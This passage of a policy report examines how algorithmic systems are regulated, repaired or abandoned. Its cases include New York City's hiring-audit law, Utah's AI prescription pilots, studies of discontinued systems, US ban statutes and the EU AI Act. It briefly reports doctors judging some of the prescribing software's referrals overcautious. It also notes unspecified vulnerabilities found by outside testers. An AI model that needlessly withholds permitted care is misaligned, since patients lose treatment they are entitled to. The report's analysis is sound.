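The larger weakness is that employers decide whether the law applies to them, and nobody checks that judgment in advance. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. A recruiter with 2,000 applications might open only the 100 with the highest scores and still claim that the score is one factor among several. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether they are covered, and cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months.

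Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The other employers may have used no such software, decided that their software fell outside the definition, or broken the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers named "null compliance". The law doesn't require employers without such software to state "we use no covered tool". That requirement would have separated the groups, because a false statement would itself be a violation.

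Employers also have a reason to decide that the audit requirement doesn't cover them. A rejected applicant could use a published audit with a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination suit. Firms with good results therefore have more reason to publish than firms with bad ones, so the posted audits probably show better results than a full set would.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city enforced the law. His staff re-examined 32 companies that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed. The department had found one case of non-compliance, and his staff found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may be lawful because the definition is loose. The comptroller's office called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law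 signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department did little proactive enforcement and handled complaints inconsistently. Complaints were a poor basis for enforcing this law in any case. Applicants often do not know that software screened them, because employers who ignore the law don't tell them, according to a newsletter from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The worst offenders are therefore the least likely to attract a complaint. Licensing boards for polygraph examiners also heard from few of the people affected.

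The department has agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, so enforcement may improve. The evidence does not show that hiring software cannot be repaired, because the law produced too few audits for anyone to know how biased the tools are, and a firm may have fixed its software privately after an audit it never posted. But an applicant in 2025 had little more protection than they would have had without the law, while employers and the city could both say that hiring software was regulated.

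### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive a state rule for one company while the office studies the results. In January 2026 the office announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic for these renewals, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026).

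A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The original list of drugs it could renew had 191 entries.

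Staged oversight starts with humans checking every decision and relaxes as evidence builds up. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires doctors to approve every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals a month. Doctronic reports monthly, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

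The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and on 20 April 2026 urged the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor has to judge whether the dose is still right and the drug still works. Without that judgment, it said, patients may stay on a poor treatment for months or years. Doctronic had argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If both are right, the software's questions could be more thorough than current practice but less thorough than good practice.

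The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. This was a good answer for the first stage, but the board objected mostly to what would follow. The two sides later set up a joint working group.

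In May the state published results from the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises. For every 100 requests, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| What the software did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 6 |
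| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed that it needed one | 19 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought the software overcautious | 9 |

Doctors thus agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed the disputed ones and approved most of them, which brings the figure to 97% if approval by either doctor counts. The second review could only raise the figure, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, and they judged each case on the information that the software had collected, so they might not have noticed a question it had failed to ask. The state has since begun an independent review.

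The benchmarks in Doctronic's agreement list the measures to track but give no figures, so they set no pass mark for judging the 91%. For another renewal pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement from doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. If the two pilots count agreement in the same way, Doctronic would have missed that standard on either measure.

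After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to analyse the cases in which its software and the doctors disagreed, and reported none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system did find vulnerabilities. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

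### Acne prescriptions and the limits of staged review

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI issue initial prescriptions. Nolla Health's app treats acne in adults, with prices starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The app examines photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions, then chooses from treatments approved in advance.

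The drugs are creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The software may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that can cause birth defects. It must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. A case it must refuse is called a "hard stop".

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages the company announced, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter stages for pilots of this type.

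| Stage | As announced at launch | In the state's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two doctors approve every prescription |
| 2 | The software prescribes alone for the next 500 patients, and a doctor reviews its decisions daily | Doctors review decisions weekly, but only once they agree with at least 95% and the software has missed no hard stops |
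| 3 | Weekly checks of a sample | Monthly audits of at least 10% |

The acne pilot has no published results yet. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in earlier real-world cases, just above the state's 95% threshold.

Staged review catches common errors better than rare ones. The table shows the chance that doctors who review every case will see an error of a given frequency at least once, assuming they recognise it.

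| Cases reviewed | Error in 1 case in 100 | Error in 1 case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (acne, first stage) | 63% | 10% |
| 250 (renewals, first stage) | 92% | 22% |
| 600 (acne, first two stages) | Over 99% | 45% |
| 1,250 (renewals, first two stages) | Over 99% | 71% |

An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would therefore more likely than not go unnoticed in the first two stages of the acne trial. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, since the usual result is irritation or a treatment that doesn't work. It is harder to accept for Doctronic's list, which includes blood thinners, as the chair of the medical board objected in PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner could cause a dangerous bleed.

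The state has partly dealt with this by tightening the renewal pilot. At first Doctronic could qualify for the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, or little more than one for each drug on its list. Now each group of medications needs 250 of its own. The state also removed butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but continuous review would remove most of the benefit, because a doctor would have to read every case. Mello worries that companies will change a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs to its list, and its co-founder said it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found some refusals overcautious.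 TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's office said it was in no rush for that to happen.

It is unsettled how federal law applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal programme. For now, patients in Utah therefore rely mostly on the state's own conditions for protection.

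### Who has to come forward

Utah's conditions have more force than New York City's largely because Utah prohibits software from prescribing without a waiver. A company that wants to sell prescribing software there has to identify itself, describe the system and accept supervision. In New York City, hiring software is legal until someone shows that an employer has skipped an audit, so an employer that skips one and says nothing faces no consequences unless the city investigates.

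The consequences of failure also differ. If a serious adverse event occurs in the acne pilot, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors must go back to approving every prescription. The company must also either insure against harm the software causes or cover claims itself, and patients keep their right to sue. By contrast, an employer in New York City whose audit shows a large gap between men and women does not have to change anything.

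No such rules governed the hospital score. Its repair depended on a hospital sharing its data, researchers knowing what to look for and the developer cooperating, which it could have refused to do. But the researchers compared the score with patients' actual illnesses, a stronger test than any Utah has published. Agreement with doctors shows that the software makes the decisions doctors would make, including the wrong ones. To find out whether patients are better or worse off, Utah would have to compare their health with that of similar people who got their prescriptions in the usual way or got none.

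## Signs that a system cannot be fixed

The hospital risk score had a fault that its developer could correct, but Los Angeles and Chicago revised their lists of likely offenders and still dropped them. Before committing to years of reform, an official in charge of a harmful system needs to know whether it can be fixed. Three groups of researchers have collected many cases of discontinued systems, which are an obvious place to look for warning signs.

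### Three studies of systems that ended

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) used expert suggestions, news reports and official documents to identify 61 cases in which governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States paused or cancelled automated systems. Governments ended 31 systems after they had begun using them, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any confirmed use, many of them on facial recognition. Doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 decisions, criticism or protest from civil society groups to 26, and legal action to 19. These figures overlap because most decisions had several causes. About half of the legal actions were city council bans, not lawsuits.

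Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns to end a system, of which 24 succeeded. They chose cases that covered many fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline. They describe six phases: someone discovers the system or its harm, critics diagnose the problem, they spread the word, the owner responds, the owner or a government decides, and the system is wound down while people seek redress. The phases can repeat or occur out of order, and many owners tried to fix the system before they gave up.

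Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents for responses such as "suspension" or "withdrawal". Of the 143 incidents they found, they kept the 91 in which an organisation had really stopped. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 and legal concerns to 38, and 85% of the systems were already in use. They also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been. Ethical concerns came up in only three of those 17 projects, while a lack of money, time or expertise came up in nine. The survey is small and its participants volunteered, but it suggests that news reports give a distorted picture of why organisations stop.

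### Why an ending is weak evidence

An organisation can drop a system that it could have repaired. Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had accused of spreading misinformation, and a university spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. The Los Angeles police chief likewise gave the city's finances as his reason for dropping PredPol. Several people in Chappidi and Singh's survey said their organisation would resume an abandoned project if it had more time or staff.

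How easily a system can be dropped also depends little on its faults. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were dropped faster than systems that governments use on people who may not know about them, and that a stand-alone chatbot was easier to switch off than an algorithm that a whole benefits office depends on. A repairable chatbot may therefore be dropped within days, while an unfixable benefits formula stays in use for years.

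The larger problem is that these studies lack a clear comparison between abandoned systems and repaired ones. Redden and colleagues studied only paused and cancelled systems, and Chappidi and Singh excluded those that the owner had merely updated or later brought back. Even if most of the cancelled systems had drawn protests, the repaired ones may have drawn them too, so protests would not distinguish the two groups. Johnson and colleagues did include 16 systems still in use, but the owner of such a system may have either fixed it or ignored the objections. They also counted a system as abandoned if a single place had dropped it, so they included PredPol even though other police departments kept it.

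Repairs can be temporary. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, names a few cases in which owners dealt adequately with a discriminatory algorithm. In one, police in Durham, England, changed a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending because it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. But Durham stopped using the tool in 2020, so Redden and colleagues list it among their cancelled systems.

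The signs below therefore come from comparing discontinued systems with those that were repaired or kept under conditions. Each has a check that an official could carry out while the system is running.

### What the system measures and how often it errs

The most basic sign is that the system does not measure what the decision depends on. To check, an official can write down in plain words what that is, such as whether a patient is ill or whether an application is correct. They can then establish the truth for a sample of past cases without using the system, and compare it with the system's output. Researchers did this for the hospital score by comparing scores with diagnoses.

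A simpler check is to alter an irrelevant detail and see whether the score changes. Retorio, a tool that assesses job applicants on video, gave the same recording a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses, according to Narayanan.

When a system gives bad results, the official also has to ask whether anyone holds a better record of what the system is meant to measure. The hospital score gave bad results, but the hospital had diagnoses in the same files as the bills and could have used those instead. The polygraph can't be fixed this way, because no known bodily response is unique to lying.

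Developers can ask whether they have reliable data before they build anything. One person in Chappidi and Singh's survey worked on a project to identify high-risk labour operations, but the team lacked reliable records of which vessels were breaking the rules. The organisation stopped the project while it was still defining the problem. The researchers who claimed to infer criminality from faces withdrew their model only after they had finished it.

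Another sign is that wrong flags outnumber correct ones at any accuracy within reach. With the same symbols as in the formula for positive predictive value, at least half of the flags are correct only if

F ≤ S × p / (1 − p)

An official can estimate the base rate by fully investigating a random sample. If 3% of welfare applications are fraudulent and a test catches 90% of them, it can wrongly flag about 2.8% of honest applicants before false accusations outnumber correct ones. The official then compares that limit with the best rate anyone has achieved on a similar task. For spies in the American nuclear laboratories, the polygraph's false alarm rate would have had to fall by a factor of 200 to meet the limit. But police facial recognition on London's railways produced one false match in more than 500,000 faces, so some tests can work even when the target is rare.

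The lowest achievable error rate depends on the task. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a paper on distributing aid, cites a growing body of research suggesting that much of the course of people's lives may be hard to predict by any method. Progress in face recognition is therefore poor evidence that systems will soon predict crime or job performance equally well.

Half is only a convenient cutoff, and the right one depends on what happens to the people flagged. Jail does far more damage than a mistaken offer of help. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to measure that damage by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents thought even short stays so harmful that, in Stevenson and Mayson's view, no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detaining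 them before trial.

### Repairs that move the harm and data that confirm the system

A system may also be beyond repair if each repair moves the harm to another group. To check for this, officials can list every group that might suffer, including combinations such as migrant women, and choose one measure of error before a repair, then recalculate it for every group afterwards. Amsterdam's correction removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in tests, but in the pilot the model wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch applicants.

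One reversal is weak evidence that a system cannot be fixed, since chance could have produced Amsterdam's gap between men and women. Two or three reversals in a row would be much stronger evidence. A conflict between measures of fairness is not a sign that a system cannot be fixed. Wang and colleagues present it as a flaw of predictive systems, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone who sorts people from groups with different base rates, including caseworkers who decide without software.

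A related problem arises when a system produces the data its owner uses to judge it. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to return to hospital. They were at lower risk only because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide who needed less care, these patients would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

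When an AI system influences the records used to judge it, officials can estimate what share of the recorded outcomes would exist if the system had never run. In policing, they can count how many crime reports came from residents and how many from officers the software had sent. In welfare, they can investigate some applications at random and keep those results separate. An office that does this has largely repaired the fault. The fault is a sign of a more serious problem when nobody can obtain independent data or the office refuses to collect it.

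### Rules, benefits and places without the system

Conditions on a system's use protect people only if staff follow them and someone enforces them. An official can check compliance more reliably by reviewing 50 recent cases drawn at random than by waiting for complaints. If none of the 50 shows a breach, the true rate is probably below about 6%. Polygraph examiners, New Orleans police and New York employers would all have done badly on such a check.

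Human review needs a separate test, because a reviewer can be present without having any influence. Raji and colleagues report that in Idaho, people who heard appeals against the disability benefits formula said they lacked the authority and expertise to question its result. An official can count how often reviewers overrule the system and ask them why they don't do so more often. The official can also check whether the system would still save money if the office paid for proper appeals. Wang and colleagues found no satisfactory way to contest a decision in any of the eight systems they studied. They suspect the reason is cost, since appeals need the staff whom automation was meant to replace.

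Another sign is a long period of use without any demonstrated benefit. An official can check for this by asking for a study that compares results with and without the system, and noting how long the system has been running. Wisconsin used a system to predict which pupils would drop out of school from 2012 to 2023, without guidance on how to act on the scores or systematic data on what schools did in response, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025). Nobody could have learned from such records whether the system helped.

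A system can make accurate predictions without helping anyone. Wang and colleagues note that a student may be likely to leave college because they are moving to another city, in which case tutoring will not keep them there. The owner of a system has usually had the best chance to study whether it helps, though a missing study does not prove that the system is useless. Governments can do such studies before adopting a system. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a burglary forecasting system called PRECOBS for about four years, commissioned an independent review, and then decided not to adopt it.

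An official can also check whether places without the system do any worse. The best comparison is between similar places or people over the same period, as in the RAND study of the Chicago list. Comparing one place before and after it drops a system is less reliable. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that removal seldom restores the earlier conditions, because habits of decision-making and contaminated records remain.

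The comparison should include simple methods as well as the one the system replaced. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, had access to 137 pieces of information about a defendant. According to Wang and colleagues, a model that used only two of them predicted almost as well. Sometimes an agency does not need to score individuals at all. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* describes a mathematical model in which choosing individuals for aid works better than giving it to whole groups or areas only if the areas are fairly equal and the budget is large.

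### The objection that remains at perfect accuracy

The last check is to ask the system's critics and the people it affects whether they would still object if it never made a mistake. COMPAS, for example, became notorious for wrongly labelling Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as White ones. Narayanan asks whether courts could justly use it if that gap did not exist. Some people would still object to jailing anyone for a crime they have not committed. Johnson and colleagues similarly point out that a better surveillance tool might speed up arrests or the separation of families.

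If people would still object to a system that worked accurately and fairly, then better data, fairer thresholds and more audits won't address their objection. The official still has to judge whether the objection is right, since almost any technology has some critics who would reject it on principle. The hospital score mostly did not face this kind of objection, because few people object to finding the sickest patients and offering them a nurse.

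### Two broader arguments

Wang and colleagues reach a more general conclusion from a similar list, which covers seven flaws in software that bases decisions on predictions about a person's future. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in each of the eight systems they checked. Because the flaws come from the method itself, they expect new systems to have them too, and they want developers to have to prove otherwise.

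Most of the signs above also appear on their list of flaws, including poor proxies, limits to prediction, unequal errors and the lack of appeals. They add gaming, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result from the system, as job applicants do when they fill a CV with words from the advertisement. They leave out objections to the wider institution, such as calls to overhaul criminal justice, because the person deciding whether to use a tool cannot act on them.

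Because every system fails every item on the list, the list cannot show which systems to give up on. The hospital score, sold as Impact Pro, is one of the eight systems Wang and colleagues discuss, and its developer greatly reduced its worst fault by changing what it predicted. They could fairly reply that this supports their argument, because the developer had to supply the kind of justification they ask for. They also accept that some changes move a system out of the category they criticise, and that the case against a tool is weaker when it hands out an opportunity instead of a burden. Their argument is therefore a good reason to demand evidence before a system is used, but a weaker reason to conclude that a particular system cannot be fixed.

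It also does not cover many of the cases here. Wang and colleagues exclude PredPol because it made decisions about places, and their definition does not fit the polygraph or facial recognition because neither predicts a person's future.

Raji and colleagues describe four kinds of failure, of which only an impossible task rules out repair in principle. Faults in engineering, deployment and marketing can all be corrected. They also argue that officials need to weigh a product's costs and benefits only if it works. A product that doesn't work has no place on the market, and existing consumer protection law may be enough to remove it.

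Impossible tasks can be hard to recognise. The argument that nobody can forecast crime without accurate crime data is convincing for drug offences. It is less convincing for shootings, because Heller and colleagues used police records to predict who would be shot, an outcome that depends much less than arrests do on where police look. An official can sometimes fix a system by changing what it predicts, since that can determine whether the task is possible.

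### The cases compared

The table applies the signs to 14 of the systems described so far. Y means the evidence supported the sign, P means the evidence partly supported it or experts disagreed, N means the evidence pointed against it, and ? means there was too little evidence to tell. For systems that ended, the scores are based on what people could have found out beforehand. Many of the scores are judgment calls.

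| System | Wrong measure | Mostly errors | Harm moves | Makes own data | Rules fail | No benefit shown | No worse without | Objection survives accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph screening by employers | Y | P | ? | ? | Y | Y | P | N | Banned, 1988 |
| Polygraph screening, Energy Department | Y | Y | ? | ? | ? | Y | ? | N | Narrowed, 2006 |
| Written integrity tests | P | Y | ? | ? | ? | P | ? | N | In use, few rules |
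| iBorderCtrl | Y | Y | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Project ended, 2019 |
| HireVue's facial analysis | Y | ? | ? | ? | ? | Y | Y | ? | Dropped by 2021 |
| Los Angeles offender list | P | ? | ? | Y | Y | Y | ? | P | Abandoned, 2019 |
| Chicago offender list | P | Y | ? | Y | Y | Y | Y | P | Abandoned, 2019 |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | P | Y | ? | P | P | Y | P | P | Abandoned, 2020 |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | P | P | Y | P | N | Y | Y | P | Abandoned, 2023 |
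| Police facial recognition | N | P | N | ? | Y | P | ? | Y | Bans in some places, conditions in others |
| Hospital risk score | Y | ? | N | P | ? | ? | ? | N | Corrected version tested, 2019 |
| Epic Sepsis Model | P | Y | ? | ? | ? | Y | ? | N | Rebuilt |
| Hiring software, New York City | ? | ? | ? | ? | Y | ? | ? | P | In use under conditions |
| AI prescribing in Utah | N | N | ? | P | N | ? | ? | N | In use under conditions |

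Border Patrol's flagging of drivers and the Dutch SyRI system are missing because their owners kept them too secret for outsiders to carry out most of the checks. Such secrecy prevents outsiders from confirming a repair, but it does not show that a system is beyond repair.

Seven of the 14 systems ended. They differ most clearly from the rest in the column for places without the system, where five of them have a Y or a P and all of the others have a question mark. Part of that difference may exist only because nobody made the comparison for the others. In some cases it would be easy to make. For instance, a hospital could compare its sepsis deaths with those of similar hospitals that never bought the alerts.

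All seven systems that ended used a wrong measure, but so did the hospital score and the sepsis model, which both had a better target available. Johnson and colleagues describe how Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, replaced its inputs and the outcome it predicted, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients. An official who also asks whether a better record exists would not mistake these two systems for ones that cannot be fixed.

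Chicago is harder to classify on the same question because a better target did exist, as later researchers showed by predicting shootings with some success. Chicago's list failed because officers used it to find suspects and it protected nobody, and a better model would not have changed either problem.

An error rate above half is also weak evidence, by itself, that a system cannot be fixed. About 88% of Epic's sepsis alerts were false, but a nurse can check a patient in minutes, and Epic could still improve the model. A face search that returns several wrong people and one right one can still help a careful detective. Such an error rate is far more serious when the flag itself does the harm, as it did for workers who lost their jobs after a polygraph test.

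Broken rules are better evidence about the people running a system than about the system itself. Police broke the rules on facial recognition while the software was improving, whereas Amsterdam followed its rules and still had to give up its system. An official who finds widespread evasion should doubt that new conditions will be followed, especially if the same office would enforce them, but the system might work well if more responsible people ran it.

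If people would object to a system even if it were perfectly accurate, that hardly predicts what will happen to it. The only clear example is facial recognition, which some cities have banned, others have banned and then allowed again, and Britain is expanding. This sign does help separate moral disputes from technical ones, so that nobody expects an accuracy test to settle a moral dispute. Another possible sign is that repairs move the harm to other groups, but there is too little evidence to judge it. Amsterdam recalculated the errors for some groups, and almost nobody else has done so for any.

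A system is least likely to be fixable when it relies on a poor measure that no better record can replace, has shown no benefit after years of use, and places without it do as well. Employer polygraph screening and PredPol come closest to showing all three signs, and no repaired system has all three. But fourteen cases that were not chosen at random are limited evidence for a rule, and one successful repair of a system with all three signs would be enough to weaken it.

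### The charge of hindsight

Anyone who picks signs from cases whose outcomes they already know will find signs that fit. A fairer test is whether someone pointed out the problem at the time, using the evidence available.

| System | What someone had already shown | Date | End | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph screening by employers | No study established that screening worked | 1983 | 1988 | 5 years |
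| Chicago offender list | People on the list were no less likely to be shot | 2016 | 2019 | 3 years |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent | March 2022 | November 2023 | 20 months |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | The city's data could not show any benefit | March 2019 | April 2020 | 13 months |

In each case the people in charge had access to the information. Most of it required no advanced technology, and Amsterdam's welfare recipients needed only a percentage. Some signs appear late, though. Nobody could have known that the bias in Amsterdam's system would reverse until the city piloted it on nearly 1,600 real applicants.

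Some early signs that facial recognition could not be fixed turned out to be misleading. New York's transit authority ran a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%, as Raji and colleagues note. Early tests of commercial face software found far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. An official in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that the technology would never work fairly, but the best products have since proved that wrong.

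These false alarms all describe how well an instrument performed at one moment, which engineers can change. Better software does not change the base rate of spies in a laboratory or the number of crimes that nobody reported. An official should therefore give little weight to a poor score on a first test and much more to a limit that would apply to any instrument. Repeated failure deserves a weight in between, and more when each new version has had a fair test.

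The best protection against hindsight is to write down in advance what would count as failure, but organisations seldom do this. Most respondents to Chappidi and Singh's survey reported no specific process for deciding whether to build a system at all, and very few of the toolkits that developers use treat abandoning a system as an acceptable result. Redden and colleagues recommend that anyone introducing a system should first have to show that it is effective, and should account publicly for how similar systems failed elsewhere.

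New York could try this with hiring software while the outcome is still open. Most of the software's row in the table is unknown, partly because the city's audits measure bias but not whether the scores predict good work. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test this. The city could ask employers for that evidence now and set a deadline. It could also decide beforehand what it will do if applicants picked by the software perform no better than qualified applicants picked by lottery.

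## How laws decide between a ban and conditions

Two American statutes, each covering whole classes of products, set a test for when regulators may stop trying to make a product safer and ban it instead. The European Union's AI Act has no such test. It lists the uses it forbids and the uses it allows under requirements.

### Two American tests

The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates household goods and toys. Under the U.S. Code's *Banned hazardous products* (2023), it can ban a product only if it finds that the product presents an unreasonable risk of injury and that "no feasible consumer product safety standard" would adequately protect the public. The commission therefore has to consider reform first. It probably could not have banned the smoke alarm that Nest recalled in 2014, because a standard requiring a failsafe would have removed the danger. A standard that no manufacturer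 could meet is not feasible, so it would not prevent a ban.

The U.S. Code's *Banned devices* lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ban a medical device that presents "substantial deception" or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. If better labelling could solve the problem, the FDA must first tell the manufacturer what to change and by when, and it can ban the device only if the manufacturer does not comply. The agency's own rule, the eCFR's *§ 895.20 General*, covers both risks that labelling "cannot" correct and risks that it "has not" corrected. A manufacturer that ignores the FDA can therefore have a device banned even though a new label would have made it safe.

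The FDA has less to rule out before a ban than the Consumer Product Safety Commission does, because new labelling is a mild kind of reform. But it also has to decide whether the risk is reasonable, by comparing the device's risks and benefits with those of other current treatments. It does not have to prove that the device has already hurt anyone.

Neither statute covers most of the systems described so far, because hiring software and police watchlists are neither consumer products nor medical devices. A legislature could use the same structure for these systems, with audits or human review in place of labelling.

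### The ban on shock devices

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts treats people with severe disabilities, some of whom have blinded themselves or broken their own bones. It makes a device that gives patients a painful electric shock when they injure themselves or attack others. About a fifth of its patients were receiving this treatment at any given time. No other facility in the United States uses shocks for this purpose.

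Regulators tried conditions first. In 1979 the FDA put such devices in a class it could control through performance standards, which it believed would make them safe. Massachusetts added much stricter rules. Before the centre could treat a patient with shocks, several clinicians had to certify the need, reviewers and a human rights committee had to approve, and a state court had to agree.

The FDA proposed a ban in 2016 and adopted it in *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020). The agency found that the shocks could cause burns, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. The shocks often stopped the behaviour at once, but the evidence did not show a lasting effect. Some patients grew used to them, and staff moved these patients from a 15-milliampere device to a 41-milliampere one. Treatments that used rewards and taught new skills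 carried much less risk and generally worked, even in difficult cases.

The centre's best argument was that its patients had already tried everything else. The label on its devices already limited them to such patients, so the condition a regulator might have added was in place. In *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024), the FDA doubted that the centre followed the label. A task force of behaviour analysts had visited in 2022 and reported that the centre rarely carried out the standard assessment of what triggers a patient's behaviour. Without that assessment, staff could not be sure that gentler treatment would fail. Labelling also could not solve the problem that many patients were unable to tell anyone the device was harming them.

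The evidence was mixed. The same task force thought the shocks could suppress dangerous behaviour for up to five years, and a Massachusetts court found in 2018 that professionals disagreed about whether shocks belonged in standard care. But the centre's own staff had written or co-written four of the five newest studies, and four of the five covered no more than four patients each.

The FDA banned shock devices for only one use. It still allowed people to wear them to help quit smoking, because a smoker usually controls the device and can stop. The centre and some patients' families sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the ban by two votes to one in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). The majority relied on a separate statute that stops the FDA from interfering with how doctors use any "legally marketed" device. Shock devices were still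 legal for smokers, so the majority held that the FDA could ban them for everyone or for no one. The majority did not rule on whether the evidence justified a ban.

Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. He saw no reason why Congress would force the agency either to abolish a beneficial use or to tolerate a dangerous one. He also noted that the FDA had banned only three devices in 45 years.

In December 2022 Congress changed the law so that the FDA may ban a device for "one or more intended uses". The FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024 and estimated that it would cost no more than $9.2 million a year, mostly from patients moving to other facilities. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that the agency expected to issue the final rule that May. JBizNews' *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out* reported that the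 month ended without a decision and that the centre was still using the devices.

The FDA had spent more than ten years trying to ban a treatment that one facility provides. Much of that delay came from a statute that, as the court read it, let regulators ban a technology entirely but not for one particular use.

### How the AI Act sorts uses

The AI Act avoids that problem because it regulates uses. Article 5 lists prohibited practices, and most of these bans have applied since February 2025. An annex lists high-risk uses, including hiring software and software that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for welfare. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

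The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a use to the high-risk list without a new law. The use must fall within an area already on the list, such as policing or employment, and must be at least as risky as the uses already there. The Commission has to consider, among other things:

- how widely organisations use the system and what harm it has already done
- whether people can opt out, and how much power the user has over them
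- how easily someone can correct or reverse the result
- how large the benefits are likely to be
- whether existing law already offers protection or redress

A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because the software performs only a narrow procedural task. It cannot do so if the system profiles people. That limit closes part of the gap New York City left when it let employers decide whether its hiring law applied to them.

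Only the European Parliament and the member states can add a prohibited practice, by passing a new law. The Act requires the Commission to review both lists every year, but the criteria above apply only to the high-risk list. The Act has no equivalent of the American question of whether any feasible standard would be enough. Lawmakers can therefore ban a use without showing that conditions would fail, or leave it on the high-risk list after conditions have failed.

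### Three prohibitions and their exceptions

The table shows how the Act treats uses like those in the earlier cases.

| Use | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
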